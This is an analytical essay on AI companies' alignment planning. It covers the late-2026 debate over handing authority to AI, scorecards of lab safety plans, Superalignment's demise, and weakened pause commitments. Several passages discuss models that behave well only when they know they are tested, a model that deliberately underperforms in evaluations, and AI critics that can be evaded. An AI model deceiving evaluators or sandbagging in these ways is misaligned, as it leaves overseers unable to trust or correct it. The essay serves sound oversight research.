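In autumn 2026 this became a public argument about whether developers intend a handoff. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments, and urged the audience to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball notes that the views are personal and not necessarily OpenAI's.

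Citing only unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed remarks by Amodei. In February Amodei had favoured leaving decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake, once society has had time to adapt. In a 2024 essay he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

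Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He would slow or stop automation in some cases, including when AI helps build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control without substantially changing what they build.

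Some people doubted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public and calls the original report's framing uncharitable at best.

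Mowshowitz has the better case on the remarks that Mills lists. Letting AI make decisions in safety-critical work is very different from letting it rule, and the economy in the essay was one possibility among others. It remains unclear how Amodei's distinction would hold up over time. For example, hospitals might let AI set drug doses because it makes fewer mistakes, and insurers might then refuse to cover doctors who overrule it. After 20 years, few doctors would be able to set a dose themselves. This could happen without anyone voting to be governed by AI, and Amodei might reasonably approve the task completed at each step.

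Mowshowitz reports that Leike has also disavowed the silent consensus. This fits Leike's January 2026 strategy, in which AI would do most alignment research but people could still read and reject it. If people lost that ability, they would in effect have handed AI the decision about how to align the next system, whatever the company intended.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave a more detailed alternative. In Mowshowitz's summary, Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak says the current path will not achieve this. Success would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

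Mowshowitz sees this as showing that "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that companies reject a handover because they know people do not want one, but that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. The day before, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that ruling out a handover is not a plan, and that without a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

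The slogan is a little unfair to Barak, who stated a goal, a mechanism and a reason to expect failure. It is fairer to the companies. Altman calls a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and OpenAI wrote on 30 November that keeping people in control was a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. Such limits might provide the cap that Barak needs, but OpenAI did not set a level for the first limit. Stephen Downes, a commentator on learning technology, thought OpenAI's principles were a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

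### Whether people can check the work

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can reliably check alignment research done by AI. If they can, the meta-plan is a reasonable way to find a plan, and the delegation that Leike proposes remains under human control.

One reader who answered the 2022 challenge gave a reason to think they cannot. People select models by their behaviour, and a capable model that knows it is being tested will behave well whether or not it is aligned. After a model passes a test, the odds that it is aligned are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the chance that an aligned model passes to the chance that a misaligned one does. If an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes a tenth of the time, a pass turns even odds into ten to one. If both always pass, the ratio is one and the company learns nothing from the test. The reader believed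 that the ratio falls to one above a certain level of capability.

A second reader, who had talked to researchers working on language models, thought OpenAI expected to avoid this because a model could have the research ability of a graduate student while being no more deceptive than GPT-3, which was hardly deceptive. That hope looks weaker now that models sometimes recognise tests. But OpenAI found serious misbehaviour in its models in 2026, so the models do not yet hide all of it, and the ratio is still above one for at least some failures.

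AI reviewers may not solve the problem. Another reply pointed out that a model could learn to avoid only the flaws its AI critic notices, so the critic would have to find every important flaw. Training such a critic requires tasks for which someone already knows all the important flaws. Such tasks exist for some kinds of work, but they are hard or impossible to create for the work that matters most.

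A harder version of the planted-error test could provide better evidence. A strong model, instead of staff, would write a set of alignment papers and hide a serious error in half of them as well as it could. Reviewers with AI help would judge the papers without knowing which ones had errors. If they caught nearly all the errors, even when the writing model was stronger than the one helping them, the critics' case would be much weaker. If the catch rate fell with each generation of models, the developers would have reason to give up the third pillar, however well their agents did on coding tasks. Even a good result would leave some doubt, since a misaligned model might deliberately underperform in the experiment.

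### Whether there will be time to correct errors

Even excellent reviewers need time to find and fix a mistake. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critic writing as CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 credits the strategy with being one of very few fully laid-out plans for lasting safety, but expects the lead to be less than a month. Greenblatt's Plan C assumed a lead of two to nine months. If a company's reviewers had to pass a monthly test three times in a row before work could resume, a one-month lead would run out before the second test.

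Acceleration makes this worse, because if every leading company doubles its pace, a rival six months behind needs only three months to catch up. The developers' best reply is that a company does not need to rely on its own lead if its competitors accept the same limits, as OpenAI proposed in November. An agreement with a stated limit and outside inspection would be strong evidence that there will be time, especially if a company then reached the limit and stopped.

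Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, wants governments to get regular reports on how much of their research companies have automated. Those reports would be more useful if they compared how much automation speeds up alignment research and capabilities research. Companies could also publish how long each serious failure went unnoticed. If staff usually find failures within days and new models take months to build, developers have time to use trial and error. The critics' position would be much stronger if a company discovered a serious failure only after the faulty model had helped train its successor.

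## What scorecards and past commitments show

Two outside projects have graded AI companies partly on their planning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what companies do about extreme risks, launched the website AI Lab Watch in April 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, began its twice-yearly AI Safety Index that December. Both found very little planning. Over the past three years, companies' record of keeping to what they publish has been mixed at best.

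### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman, working alone and without funding, listed actions that would make a catastrophe less likely and scored each company on the public evidence that it had taken them. When he launched the site, one reader argued that a company should get credit for a safeguard it did not need yet if it had a credible plan to add it once its models became powerful. But a company could then earn points just by promising to act. Another critic thought the site already gave too many points for voluntary promises, which are easy to break.

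In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with one written from scratch. Its Planning category asks companies to plan "for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety isn't easy". The plan should cover both making their own systems safe and using those systems to make the world safer. On 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave these scores:

| Company | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|
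| Google DeepMind | 26% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 14% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 17% |
| Meta | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 1% |

Planning had a weight of only 6%, so it added about 1.6 points to DeepMind's total and 0.8 to Anthropic's. OpenAI came third overall with no credit for planning.

DeepMind's lead probably reflects its long paper of April 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists that paper as DeepMind's public alignment agenda and lists none for OpenAI. OpenAI scored zero even though it had already published its 2025 page on safety and alignment. That page mostly gives principles, whereas the category covers what a company would do if danger came early and safety turned out to be hard.

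The exact percentages deserve little trust. Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 50% would mean and got no answer. The gap between 26% and 14% could easily come from one person's judgement calls, but it is harder to explain that way why no company got more than about a quarter of the marks. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it does not cover anything the companies published in 2026.

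### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies. For existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received D+, Google DeepMind received D, and the other six received F. On the panel's scale, a D means "vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control" and an F means no credible strategy.

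Each reviewer gives a company a single letter grade for existential safety, which covers more than its plan. The grade combines four indicators: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. According to the institute, the three leaders scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. It counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba four and the others none. Combining the indicators helps explain how DeepMind could come first for planning on one scorecard and third for existential safety on the other.

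The strategy indicator sets a very high standard. A company should have a detailed agenda that is "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. It should be able to detect misaligned systems, stop them from escaping control, and say when it would halt development. It also needs a roadmap for defending against government-backed hackers, and a plan for how it would govern superintelligence, keep insiders from seizing power with it, and share the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment. The 2022 challenge asked for far less. MIRI, which issued that challenge, had no plan of its own and could not have met this standard either.

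The institute also asked companies whether they had a plan to keep AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. Five companies returned the survey, and none answered "no" to this question.

| Company | Grade | Evidence on strategy | Has a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | Three scenarios from 2023; research agendas; risk tiers for loss of control | Yes, internally |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2025 page on safety and alignment; $7.5 million for outside alignment research; conditional promise to halt | Yes, publicly |
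| Google DeepMind | D | April 2025 paper; updated safety framework; new approach to interpretability | No answer shown |
| Meta | F | Loss of control added to its safety framework | Yes, publicly |
| Z.ai | F | Survey answers only | Yes, internally |
| xAI | F | Risk framework from August 2025; no later progress | No survey returned |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | None | No survey returned |

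Two of the answers confuse a plan with a safety framework. Meta gave its framework as its public plan. Anthropic said its plan was internal and, when asked why it had not published the plan, linked to a compliance framework. Z.ai said it had kept its plan private because the field was moving fast and the solutions were uncertain. Larger developers give a similar reason for not writing a detailed plan at all.

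The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had "no explicit strategy" that explains how they will ensure alignment or control. DeepMind's paper states five assumptions and two lines of defence, but the institute treats it as a research agenda by DeepMind's safety team, and distinguishes strategies declared by a company's leaders from proposals by its researchers. Bensinger made a similar distinction in 2022 when he asked each organisation to announce a plan as its own. The institute also found that none of the nine companies has published a numerical limit on the chance that its alignment or control methods will fail, a finding that requires less judgement.

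#### How far to trust the grades

Reviewers choose how much each indicator counts, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers behind a D+ agreed or were widely split. Even if all seven had graded this domain, one reviewer changing a grade by two full letters would move the average by about 0.29 grade points, nearly the gap between D and D+. One reviewer's grade could therefore account for the difference between DeepMind and the other two leaders.

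Some reviewers also disagree with the companies about what the problem is. One considered alignment inadequate as a main safety strategy because in some cases, such as chatbots that flatter suicidal users, alignment is arguably "working 'too well'". That reviewer might give a low grade to even an excellent alignment plan. Another reviewer, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's results page. Reviewers with strong views may be right, but their views are a reason to want each reviewer's grades and reasoning.

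The institute both assesses companies and campaigns. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. Whether a company has endorsed the statement is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but it does not directly affect the existential safety grades. The institute's staff do not assign grades, but they choose the indicators and write the summaries that the reviewers read.

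The report also contains careless errors. Its text gives the highest existential safety grade as C-, but the highest in its table is D+. OpenAI's overall grade is C in the table and C+ in the discussion.

Even so, the main finding agrees with AI Lab Watch's, which came from a different method and a different judge. The two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used Stein-Perlman's data to count safety research. That overlap concerns research, not planning.

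Earlier editions look much the same. In July 2025 no company scored above a D, and a reviewer quoted in The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) said that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described "critical gaps in risk management and safety planning" in both its summer and winter editions. The rise from D to D+ since July 2025 is too small to count as progress, particularly as the panel has changed.

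### Superalignment

OpenAI once had an alignment plan with a goal, a deadline and committed resources. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist at the time. The team's task was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised to devote to it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

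The method came from the third pillar of OpenAI's 2022 approach, which was to build an automated alignment researcher. The team would train this model with the help of scalable oversight, then run it on a great deal of computing power. The team would check the model by automatically searching its behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

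That last step could have revealed failure in a way that nothing in OpenAI's 2022 post could. If a deliberately misaligned model had passed the checks, the team would have known that the checks did not work. In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed but did not say what it would do if the team failed. The goal was also somewhat unclear. A reader asked whether OpenAI meant to build the automated researcher within four years or only to understand how to build one, and later reported hearing from an insider that it meant to build one.

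The computing budget was less generous than it sounded. The 20% was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If the company had 100 units of computing power that month and doubled its supply every year, it would have 1,600 units by July 2027, and the promised 20 would be 1.25% of them. A participant in the discussion of AI Lab Watch's launch made this point when someone called the promise a "hard commitment to safety". The promise also had no schedule, so OpenAI could delay using most of the promised computing power without clearly breaking its commitment.

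In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A TechCrunch report that Stein-Perlman collected that month includes a similar account from someone on the team.

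These sources were anonymous, and the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. But former staff had good reason to hide their names. The journalist Kelsey Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees, which forbade them ever to criticise the company or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. The silence of other former staff is therefore only weak evidence that they had no complaints.

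A participant in the AI Lab Watch discussion gave a different account, having heard OpenAI employees complain that Superalignment had too much computing power and they had too little. Both accounts could be true, since the team might have had more than other teams and still received far less than 20%. Members of the team also spoke of saving their allocation until AI could do the research, which would explain low use at first but not why the company refused their requests.

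Altman replied publicly that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The company said it was moving the team's work into its wider research groups. Neither reply gave a figure for the computing power. OpenAI could argue that it had until July 2027 to deliver, and that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the promise did not include any reporting.

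The loss of a separate deadline for alignment may matter more than the missing chips. Superalignment was supposed to produce an automated alignment researcher by July 2027, but OpenAI's current target, set for March 2028, is a general AI researcher.

### Pause commitments

Until recently, the nearest thing that most companies had to a plan for failure was a promise to stop. Their safety frameworks said that if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, they would halt its development or keep it from release. Four companies have since weakened those promises, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison of old and new versions shows:

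| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay release whenever safety procedures fall behind | Delay as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
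| Google DeepMind | "Would put on hold" development or release | "May involve" a hold in version 2; no such commitment in version 3 |
| Meta | Stop at the critical threshold; no release at the high one | Develop, or release, with mitigations |

Anthropic's case is the clearest because its original promise was the most explicit. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined capability levels and the safety procedures each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build a more capable model before it could follow the procedures for that model's level, regardless of what anyone else was doing.

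RSP 3.0, published in early 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so strong measures taken by one regardless of what its competitors do could be counterproductive. This is a serious argument, because if the most careful company stops for a year and its rivals carry on, the world gets the same dangerous systems from less careful people. The company that stopped would also have less money for safety research and less influence on regulation.

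Every company can reason this way. If five companies each conclude that stopping alone would achieve nothing, none of them stops, even if all five would prefer that everybody did. Anthropic's remaining promise also applies only while it thinks it is well ahead, so in a close race the promise could lapse just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. One reviewer for the index concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

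Anthropic did add some checks. About once a year, an outside party will review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. If it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, at least one external reviewer must see a much fuller version. If the company wants to proceed largely because its rivals pose a greater risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must approve the report. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it replaces some firm commitments with public goals. An honest goal may be more useful than a promise the company expects to break, but it gives outsiders less to rely on.

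The documents leave companies free to proceed in some circumstances where they had once promised to stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", but the documents do not state such a plan.

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for slowing or pausing AI development under certain conditions. All wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

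### Whether publication binds a company

Publication made these changes visible. Readers can compare DeepMind's three versions and see that it changed "would" to "may" and then dropped the word. In May 2024 OpenAI published a single overall risk rating for its model GPT-4o, and critics quickly pointed out that its own framework had promised a rating for each category of risk. They could notice this only because OpenAI had made the framework public.

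But companies have so far faced few consequences for breaking or rewriting their promises. After RSP 3.0, Anthropic still had the highest overall grade in the index and the highest for safety frameworks. Those grades may be fair, because a weakened framework can still be the most detailed one available, but they put little pressure on Anthropic to restore its promise.

State law puts limited pressure on companies to keep their commitments. A company that quietly ignored its framework would face legal risk in California, and Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even if SB 53 had applied to Anthropic's 2023 promise, Anthropic could have replaced it with the 2026 version. The law probably wouldn't cover a research budget like Superalignment's unless the company chose to include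 it in its framework.

Publication may still have an effect. Superalignment might have received even less computing power if OpenAI had made the promise in private, and commitments that companies keep rarely make the news. OpenAI also paused work several times in 2026 under a framework it had already loosened, so weaker wording does not always lead to weaker behaviour. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause and for how long. A promise would bind more tightly if the company needed someone else's consent to change it, or had to wait six months before the change took effect.
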